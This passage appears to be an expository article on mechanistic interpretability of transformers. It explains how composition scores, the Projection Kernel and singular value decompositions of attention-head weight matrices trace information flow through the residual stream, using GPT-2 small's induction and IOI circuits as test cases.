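# Factorizing transformer weight matrices to trace information flow through the residual stream

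## How transformer components read from and write to the residual stream

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, uses a stack of layers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of simple units called neurons, which processes one position at a time. Training sets the numbers in these components, called weights, and nobody chooses what the components end up computing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the model's internals. One way is to multiply the weight matrices of two components to see what information could pass from one to the other, or to split a matrix into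 simpler factors to see along which directions it passes information.

The algebra works because components communicate only through the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position. Every component adds its output to this vector, and later components take their input from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this view in the form that most later work uses. The usual test model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, a residual stream of width $d = 768$, and 3,072 neurons in each layer. It is much smaller than current models, so whole-model calculations take little compute, and researchers have already traced some of its behaviour by other methods.

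### A running sum

At position $i$ the stream starts as the embedding of the token there (a learned vector for that token) plus a learned vector for the position. Each component then adds something. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that layer $\ell$ receives as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$ at that position. The equation is exact.

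"Reading" is shorthand for multiplying the stream by a fixed matrix $R$, the component's read matrix. Multiplication distributes over addition, so

$$R x_i = R\,\mathrm{emb}(t_i) + R\,\mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} R\,\Delta_c(i).$$

The reader's input falls apart into one term per writer. Suppose now that a writer produces its output by applying a write matrix $W$ to some internal vector $z$. Its term is then $RWz$. The vector $z$ changes with every text, but $RW$ does not, and anyone holding the weights can compute it before the model has seen a single token. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, since they act like direct connections between components that may lie many layers apart. (Real models also rescale the stream before each read, a complication that can wait.)

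The smallest example is a transformer with no layers. The embedding matrix $W_E$ writes to the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ reads from it to produce a score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. The whole model is the product $W_U W_E$, a table with one entry for each ordered pair of tokens. It can at best approximate how often one token follows another, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". The same product appears as one term in every larger transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full sum for the logits, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. Each head's term shows its direct contribution to a given token's logit.

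The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning in this description. Replacing every write matrix $W$ with $QW$ and every read matrix $R$ with $RQ^\top$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, leaves their products unchanged: $(RQ^\top)(QW) = RW$. Analyses therefore focus more on directions and matrix products than on individual coordinates.

### The mathematics

Vectors are columns throughout, and matrices multiply them from the left, so in $RW$ the writing matrix $W$ acts first. Some papers describe the same objects with different conventions. Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors, which reverses the order of every product, and Elhage and colleagues store some of a head's matrices in transposed form.

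A *rank-one matrix* is a column times a row, $uv^\top$. With $u = (1,2)^\top$ and $v = (3,1)^\top$ it is

$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $u = (1,2)$ and $v = (3,1)$, the rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ maps a vector $x$ to $(v^\top x)\,u$. It computes one number, $v^\top x = 3x_1 + x_2$, and multiplies $u$ by that number. So a rank-one matrix reads along one direction, $v$, and writes along one direction, $u$. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The outputs of a rank-2 matrix vary in two independent directions, however many rows the matrix has.

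A *subspace* is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Two directions in three-dimensional space give a plane through the origin, and the outputs of a rank-64 matrix fill a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

The *Frobenius norm* $\|M\|_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the matrix above, it is $\sqrt{9+1+36+4} \approx 7.07$.

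The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

in which the input directions $v_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as do the output directions $u_k$, and the singular values $\sigma_k \geq 0$ give the strength of each part. The diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 is already in this form. It has two parts, of strength 4 and 3, and its Frobenius norm is 5, because the squared singular values always add up to the squared norm. One can therefore speak of the share that each part carries, here 16/25 and 9/25. If a few parts carry nearly everything, the rest can go with little loss.

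### Attention heads

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ (for query, key, value and output). In GPT-2 small each is 768 by 64. At position $i$ the head forms a query $W_Q^\top x_i$, a list of 64 numbers, and takes its dot product with the key $W_K^\top x_j$ of each position $j$ up to and including its own. It divides these dot products by $\sqrt{64}$, and a softmax turns them into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. Then it forms a value $W_V^\top x_j$ at each of these positions, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$ to get a vector of width 768.

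Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps, and the calculation collapses into two products:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$. The QK matrix takes two stream vectors and returns one number, which scores how strongly one position attends to the other. The OV matrix takes one stream vector and returns another, and so determines what the head moves. Either can change without the other. With the attention weights held at the values they took on some text, the head is a purely linear map, a trick that Elhage and colleagues use to turn an entire attention-only model into a linear function of its tokens.

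Both products are 768 by 768 matrices with 589,824 entries each, but their rank is at most 64 because everything that passes through them is reduced to 64 numbers along the way. Wang notes that in trained models all 64 singular values are normally above zero, though a much smaller number often account for most of the effect. The products are also the right objects to study because the separate factors contain arbitrary choices that have no effect on the model. For example, rotating the 64-dimensional space inside the head changes both $W_O$ and $W_V$ but not $W_{OV}$.

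Transformer code usually concatenates the results of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. This is mathematically equivalent to splitting the matrix into 12 blocks, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding each product to the residual stream separately. Each head has one way of writing to the stream and three ways of reading from it, so an earlier component can affect its queries, keys or values.

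Transformer components write to more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so they have to share directions even when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads with 64 output directions each could exactly fill the stream's 768 dimensions without overlapping, but the model has 144 heads. Neurons add many more directions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

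### Neurons

An MLP neuron is simpler than a head. It has one read direction $r_m$ and one write direction $w_m$, each a vector of width 768, and between them a nonlinear function $g$:

$$\Delta_m = g(r_m^\top x)\, w_m.$$

The layer's output is the sum of its 3,072 neurons' outputs, plus a constant. In GPT-2, $g$ is the GELU function, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged. Without $g$, the neuron would be the rank-one matrix $w_m r_m^\top$. With $g$, we can still multiply $r_m^\top$ by the write weights of earlier components, or a later component's read matrix by $w_m$, but no fixed matrix maps the neuron's input to its output. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, the neurons, unlike the internal dimensions of an attention head, can't be rotated into one another without changing the layer's output, so each individual neuron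 is well defined.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list changes to these components in newer models: attention heads that share keys and values and MLPs with an extra gate (both in Llama 3), and layers that choose among several MLPs (DeepSeek-V3). The survey still starts from the same sum, the embedding plus everything the components have added.

### Two circuits with known answers

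To test a method for finding connections in the weights, researchers need cases where the connections are already known. They mostly use two circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

The first is the induction circuit. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with this circuit favours "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the last time. The circuit uses two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, so at "sat" it writes into the stream that the preceding token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this information in the key at "sat". The head therefore attends to "sat", and its OV matrix raises the score of "sat" as the next token. The circuit does not rely on a list of word pairs, so it also works on random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*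 (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely to come next.

Researchers usually test how much induction heads matter by ablation, which means removing a component or freezing its output and measuring what changes. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three somewhat larger models. Prediction of synthetic sequences fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped severely in the one with 3 billion, while removing equal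 numbers of other heads had little effect. The circuit also seems to have a simple structure in the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved for a minimal task and a modified transformer that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that 3 of those dimensions account for the head's emergence.

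The second test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The figure depends on the prompts and the scoring, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. Some papers write this as L9H9.

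| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
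| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

Three heads, one from each main class, illustrate how the circuit works. At the second "John", head 3.0 attends to the first "John" and writes that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. At the final "to", head 8.6 reads this information through its values and writes it into the stream. Head 9.9 reads it there through its query, which shifts the head's attention from "John" to "Mary", and then copies "Mary". This route mostly carries position information. When Wang and colleagues altered the two kinds of information separately, the position of the first "John" had more than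 twice the effect of the name itself. The induction circuit works through keys, so together the two test cases cover all three ways one head can affect another.

The evidence for the IOI circuit came largely from path patching, which runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one head's output, along chosen routes only, with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the route mattered. Wang and colleagues used the weights directly in only a small part of the work. For the name movers, they passed the residual stream at a name through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They did not run the corresponding weight checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

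The circuit is a good but incomplete reference for checking results. On its own, it retains 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. However, a search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs above the first layer.

### Possible paths and used paths

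Weights determine which components can pass information directly to each other, but finding out what they pass on a given text requires activations, the vectors that arise when the model runs on that text. If $RW$ is zero, the writer cannot pass anything directly to that reader on any input. If $RW$ is large, the writer can pass information to the reader, provided that it writes along the right directions and that any attention head needed to fetch the information attends to the right place. Wang therefore describes a map built from weights as one of potential connectivity rather than traffic.

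The backup name movers show that a head's weights can give it a capacity that is barely visible when the intact model runs. Several of these heads can copy names much as head 9.9 does, yet they normally contribute little. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the backup heads compensated, and the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

Activations have the opposite weakness, since they cover only the texts that were run. When "Mary had a good day." is added to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice, GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from under 1%. The S-inhibition heads then also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the sentences used to trace the circuit.

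## Composition scores: multiplying what one component writes by what another reads

A head can read an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Each route has its own virtual weights, the product of a read matrix and a write matrix. Layers between the two heads don't change these weights, but a component there can cancel the information by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose write direction is almost opposite to their read direction. The product also leaves out indirect routes. The virtual weights for a route through a third head are a product of three matrices.

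GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, each with three 768 by 768 products. Nobody can inspect that many numbers, so researchers reduce each product to a single score, though they disagree about how.

### Queries, keys and values

Let $W$ be the earlier head's OV matrix, and let $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ belong to the later head. At position $i$ the earlier head adds $Wu_i$ to the stream, where $u_i$ is the average of the stream vectors it read, weighted by its attention. Wang separates this contribution from everything else in the stream, $x_i = \bar x_i + W u_i$, and substitutes the sum into the later head's attention score. The score is linear in each of its two stream vectors, so four terms result:

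$$\sqrt{64}\;\text{score}_{ij} = \bar x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\bar x_j + \bar x_i^\top (W_{QK}W)\,u_j + \bar x_j^\top (W_{QK}^\top W)\,u_i + u_i^\top (W^\top W_{QK} W)\,u_j.$$

The first term does not involve the earlier head. In the second term, the earlier head's output enters through the key, so $W_{QK}W$ is the matrix for K-composition. The induction circuit relies on this term, with $i$ at the second "cat" and $j$ at "sat".

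In the third term, the earlier head's output enters through the query, and the Q-composition matrix is $W_{QK}^\top W$. Without the transpose, this would be the K-composition matrix. In the IOI circuit, head 8.6 acts on name mover head 9.9 through this term.

The last term has the earlier head on both sides. Wang shows that it needs no separate score because, after the normalization described below, it can't be larger than either the K-composition or the Q-composition term. It is therefore zero whenever either of them is. In GPT-2 small, it is at most 0.35 times the size of the smaller one.

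V-composition works differently, because it leaves the later head's attention alone and changes what the head moves. If $a_{ij}$ are the later head's attention weights and $a'_{jk}$ the earlier head's, the later head's output at position $i$ includes

$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,a'_{jk}\Big)\, W_{OV}W\,x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the stream as the earlier head read it. This is the formula for a single head. Its OV matrix is $W_{OV}W$, and it attends from $i$ to $k$ to the extent that the later head attends from $i$ to some $j$ and the earlier head from $j$ to $k$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two previous-token heads in a row, for example, form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Queries and keys allow no such reduction, because their effect passes through the softmax.

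### The composition score

To measure how much a reader with matrix $R$ takes in from a writer with matrix $W$, Elhage and colleagues divide the Frobenius norm of the product by the norms of the two factors:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

$R$ is $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, $W_{QK}^\top$ for Q-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. Doubling all the weights of either head leaves $C$ unchanged. Wang calls the same quantity the coupling coefficient and applies it to any pair of components. For two neurons, the coefficient is the absolute cosine similarity between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction.

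The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. Write the reader as $R = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k r_k^\top$ and the writer as $W = \sum_\ell s_\ell\, w_\ell b_\ell^\top$, so that the $r_k$ are the directions the reader reads and the $w_\ell$ the directions the writer writes. Multiplying the two sums gives

$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \sigma_k s_\ell\,(r_k^\top w_\ell)\; a_k b_\ell^\top.$$

The matrices $a_k b_\ell^\top$ all have norm one and are perpendicular to each other if one treats them as long vectors. By Pythagoras, the squared norm of the product is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by $\|R\|_F^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ and $\|W\|_F^2 = \sum_\ell s_\ell^2$ leaves

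$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k'} \sigma_{k'}^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell'} s_{\ell'}^2},$$

where $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between $r_k$ and $w_\ell$. So the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. A pair of directions counts for a lot if the reader reads strongly along one and the writer writes strongly along the other.

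The weights add up to one, so $C$ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when $RW$ is zero. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has rank one and the two directions coincide, and attention heads normally stay far below that. Even two heads that share all 64 of their directions, with equal strength on each, would score only $1/8$. The composition score measures how selectively two components connect, not how much information could pass between them. A component that read all 768 directions of the stream equally would receive everything, but it would have the same low score with every writer.

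The baseline for a composition score is the value expected from unrelated components. Suppose the writer keeps its singular values but has random output directions. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to one and, by symmetry, have equal averages, so each squared cosine between a write direction and a read direction averages $1/d$. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of these squared cosines, its expected value is also $1/d$, whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

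How far individual scores scatter around this level does depend on the singular values. Wang's formula for the variance, rewritten in terms of the shares, is

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\Big).$$

The sums $\sum p_k^2$ and $\sum q_\ell^2$ are large when a few directions carry most of the weight. Heads whose weight is concentrated this way can reach a high score by chance more easily than heads that spread their weight evenly, so two equal scores may not be equally good evidence of a connection.

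### An example with eight dimensions

Suppose a stream has width $d = 8$ and axes $e_1, \dots, e_8$. The writer writes along $e_1$ with strength 2 and along $e_2$ with strength 1. The reader reads along $e_2$ with strength 3 and along $e_3$ with strength 1.

The writer's squared strengths are 4 and 1, so $e_2$ carries a share of $1/5$. The reader's are 9 and 1, so $e_2$ carries a share of $9/10$. The other combinations of directions are perpendicular and contribute nothing. Hence

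$$C^2 = \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac15\cdot 1 = 0.18, \qquad C \approx 0.42.$$

The score expected by chance is $1/8 = 0.125$, and the standard deviation from the formula above is about 0.105, so this pair scores only half a standard deviation above chance. Yet $e_2$ is a dedicated channel between the two components, and it is the direction the reader reads most strongly. The score is close to chance because the writer puts four fifths of its weight on $e_1$, which the reader does not read. In a real model, many components read a head's output, so much of the head's weight may lie along directions unrelated to the connection being scored.

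### What the score found in small models

Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism of the induction circuit by computing composition scores for a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were induction heads.

A composition score has a magnitude but no sign, so it can't show what the connection does. A head that attends more to matching tokens and one that attends less to them could have the same score. Elhage and colleagues therefore also looked at the eigenvalues of the K-composition term, expressed as a map from tokens to tokens. These were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads, as expected if each token attends more to keys that contain the same token.

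They later corrected the diagram. Their software had moved one factor from the front of the matrix product to the back, which preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. (For $A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, $AB$ is zero and $BA$ is not.) By accident, the faulty calculation measured how much the later head's query and the previous-token head's output used the same information. This is very specific to induction, so the calculation filtered out most other composition. The corrected scores still show the strong link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the wiring of even this model is more complicated than the original diagram showed.

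V-composition seems to matter little there. To check this without relying on the score, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly, first letting only the embeddings reach the output, then adding paths through one head, then paths through two. Adding the two-head paths improved the model's predictions only slightly.

Other small models distribute composition differently. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the IOI task with six names. One model, with two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of width 8, passed information between the layers mainly through queries and keys. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images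 from examples given earlier in the sequence. They found three previous-token heads in the first layer and many induction heads in the second. In ablations, each of the three was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy, so the connections between the two groups were many-to-many. They also found non-negligible V-composition.

### Noise in larger models

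Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the score on GPT-2 small, using pairs of heads known to interact in the IOI circuit. For example, head 3.0 feeds the values of head 7.9, which feeds the queries of head 9.9. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random heads, and Merullo and colleagues called the results "largely noisy and uninterpretable".

They also cite Singh and colleagues for the claim that the score is very noisy in larger models. But the model in that paper is a two-layer attention-only transformer, so its results can't show whether size causes the noise. They do suggest another cause, which is that when several heads do the same job, no single pair of heads has to score much higher than the others.

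The score works in some cases in GPT-2 small. Wang scored every pair of heads in the model and found that, for each of the five induction heads, the previous-token head 4.11 had the highest K-composition score. Merullo and colleagues describe failures in a different circuit, and their two examples involve composition through values and queries.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give several reasons why the score can mislead. The main one is that a few directions with large singular values can outweigh all the others, as in the eight-dimensional example. Norms also vary with depth. In GPT-2 small, the norms of the QK matrices fall from layer 0 onward, while those of the OV matrices rise. Dividing by the norms does not always remove these differences, because the numerator does not always grow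 in proportion. For V-composition, pairs with larger norms tend to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of $-0.39$. A ranking across the whole model therefore partly reflects which layers the heads are in.

Using the Frobenius norm also assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions, because the squared norm of a matrix is the average squared length of its output for such inputs. The vectors in a real residual stream vary much more along some directions than others. A product can therefore have a large norm because of directions the model rarely uses, or a small norm even though it transmits the few directions that vary most.

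### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues respond by leaving out strength. They measure how much the 64-dimensional subspace to which the earlier head can write overlaps with the 64-dimensional subspace from which the later head forms its queries, keys or values.

They do this with principal angles. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the subspaces have dimensions. Two planes in ordinary space that meet in a line have a first principal angle of zero, along the line, and a second equal to the angle at which the planes meet.

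The Projection Kernel is the sum of the squared cosines. For two subspaces of dimension $m$,

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. Nobody has to carry out the search, since the cosines are the singular values of $U^\top U'$. The result lies between 0 and $m$. If the subspaces have some directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, it counts the common directions.

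$\mathrm{PK}/m^2$ is what $C^2$ would be if both components had equal strength along all $m$ of their directions, so its expected value for random subspaces is again $1/d$. The expected value of the kernel itself is $m^2/d$, which for GPT-2 small is $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ out of a possible 64. With equal shares, the variance formula gives the kernel a standard deviation of about 0.11, which agrees with the normal approximation that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces. They advise against using this approximation as a strict significance test, because the scores of trained heads have a different spread, even for the combination of weights closest to random.

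In the eight-dimensional example, the writer's plane contains $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the reader's contains $e_2$ and $e_3$. They share one of two directions, so the kernel is 1. The chance level is $4/8 = 0.5$, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The pair is therefore two standard deviations above chance on the kernel, compared with half a standard deviation on the composition score.

The methods also use different weights. The composition score uses the later head's whole QK matrix, while the Projection Kernel uses only that head's query weights or key weights, along with the earlier head's output weights but not its value weights. So the two scores may differ because the Projection Kernel drops the singular values or because it drops the other matrix in each pair.

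### How well each score finds known heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two strongest previous-token heads with the induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The kernel for K-composition was large only for the two pairs that link a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and was relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

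In GPT-2 small the two scores broadly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs. This agreement disappears among the highest-scoring pairs, which a researcher looking for circuits would examine first. For pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations are $-0.25$ for Q-composition, $-0.11$ for K-composition and 0.19 for V-composition.

Several of the head pairs with the highest kernel values are plausible connections. The S-inhibition head 8.10 connects to the queries of the name mover 9.6 and the backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6, and the previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 connect to the keys of induction heads. The composition score gives more weight to early heads with no known role and to pairs many layers apart.

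To measure the difference, Yamagiwa and colleagues marked 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as belonging to a known class. These were the heads in the IOI classes, plus further previous-token and induction heads that they identified from the model's behaviour. They then ranked all pairs of heads by each score and measured how early the marked heads appeared, using the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of the heads found so far that are marked, and recall is the share of marked heads found so far. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads are marked.

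They repeated the test on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which have different architectures and roughly half a billion parameters each. A third method in the comparison applies the composition score to single weight matrices, such as $W_O$ and $W_Q$, so it drops the partner matrices but keeps the singular values.

| Model | Score | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
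| | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| | Composition score, single matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection Kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 |
| | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| | Composition score, single matrices | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection Kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 |
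| | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 |
| | Composition score, single matrices | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 | 0.222 |

The Projection Kernel has the best average in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the composition score does barely better than chance, which is consistent with what Merullo and colleagues found. The third method helps explain the gap. In GPT-2 small, most of the improvement comes from dropping the singular values, but in BLOOM-560M about two thirds comes from dropping the partner matrices, and in Qwen2 the two steps contribute about equally. So the results don't show that singular values are the only problem, or always the largest one.

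The test is also fairly indirect. A score does well if it finds heads that belong to known classes, whether or not anyone has shown that the two heads in a pair interact. Finding other kinds of circuits would not improve a method's result. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the IOI labels and suggest testing on other circuits.

All the methods do worse or less consistently on V-composition. In GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity reach 0.409 and 0.428, well above the kernel's 0.289, and in Qwen2 the ordinary composition score beats the kernel. Only one of the 20 strongest value connections under the kernel joins two heads with known roles, and the connection from head 3.0 to head 8.6, on which the IOI circuit depends, is missing. One reason may be that value connections rarely take up much of either head. Wang finds that 65% of the head pairs in GPT-2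 small score significantly below chance on V-composition and only 25% score significantly above it.

The kernel did reveal one head that nobody had been looking for, head 4.7 in GPT-2 small. Through its values, it reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and it writes to directions that many later heads use for their keys. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it attends almost entirely to its own position, and they call such a head an identity head. It could collect information from earlier heads and pass it on in a form that later heads can use. However, the residual stream already carries that information forward at the same position, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open what the head adds.

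### Keeping or dropping the singular values

The eight-dimensional example shows what is at stake. If the writer and reader keep their directions and only their strengths change, the Projection Kernel stays at 1 while the composition score moves from far above chance to almost nothing:

| Writer's strength along $e_1$, $e_2$ | Reader's strength along $e_2$, $e_3$ | $C^2$ (chance 0.125) | PK (chance 0.5) |
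|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2, 0.01 | 3, 1 | 0.00002 | 1 |

The last row shows why to keep the singular values. A writer that writes along $e_2$ with strength 0.01 sends almost nothing to the reader, and a measure of communication should reflect that. Trained heads have many weak directions, and the kernel counts each of them as much as the strongest.

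Wang makes a related argument for using the whole QK matrix. A head's key weights may read a direction that its queries never match. That direction has no effect on attention, and its singular value in $W_{QK}$ is close to zero, so it is correctly excluded from the composition score, whereas it would count toward a score based on $W_K$ alone.

The second and third rows support the other side. The channel along $e_2$ exists in both, but whether it stands out depends on how strongly the two components use $e_1$ and $e_3$ for other purposes. A large singular value also shows only that a head would respond strongly to a certain input, which may seldom occur. When looking for candidate connections to test later, it may be better to include some weak ones than to miss a real one because a head also does unrelated work. The detection results favour this view, at least for queries and keys in small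 models.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' further objection to the composition score is less convincing, because it also applies to the Projection Kernel. Inserting an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between reader and writer, $RW = (RA)(A^{-1}W)$, leaves the product unchanged but changes the score, because the norms of the factors change. The kernel depends on the angles between directions in the stream, and $A$ changes these unless it is a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection or an overall rescaling. Using either score means assuming that the ordinary notion of angle in the residual stream is the right one.

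Both measures also reduce many terms to a single number. For two heads in GPT-2 small, $C^2$ is a sum of $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ terms, one for each combination of a read direction and a write direction. The kernel sums a table of the same size with equal weights. If two heads communicate along one direction, the evidence may be in only a few of these terms, and either sum can hide it. Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal when they split a head into its rank-one components and scored each one separately. In head 8.6, the component that connects most strongly to the name mover head 9.9 is only the third largest.

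## Splitting attention heads into rank-one channels

### From one matrix to 64 components

The singular value decomposition of a head's OV matrix gives

$$W_{OV}\,x = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x)\,u_k.$$

Each component reads along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. For a QK matrix, the sum is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

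Here a component has one query direction and one key direction. It raises the attention score if the measurements along these two directions have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

The components are conventionally ordered from strongest to weakest. Merullo and colleagues number them from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the component unchanged, so the choice of which end of a direction is positive is arbitrary. If two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their directions into each other, so the plane they span is more meaningful than either direction alone.

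Computing all this doesn't require decomposing a 768 by 768 matrix. The OV matrix is a product of two thin matrices, $W_O W_V^\top$, and a standard routine called QR decomposition factors them as $W_O = Q_O T_O$ and $W_V = Q_V T_V$. The columns of $Q_O$ and $Q_V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $T_O$ and $T_V$ are only 64 by 64. Then

$$W_{OV} = Q_O\,(T_O T_V^\top)\,Q_V^\top,$$

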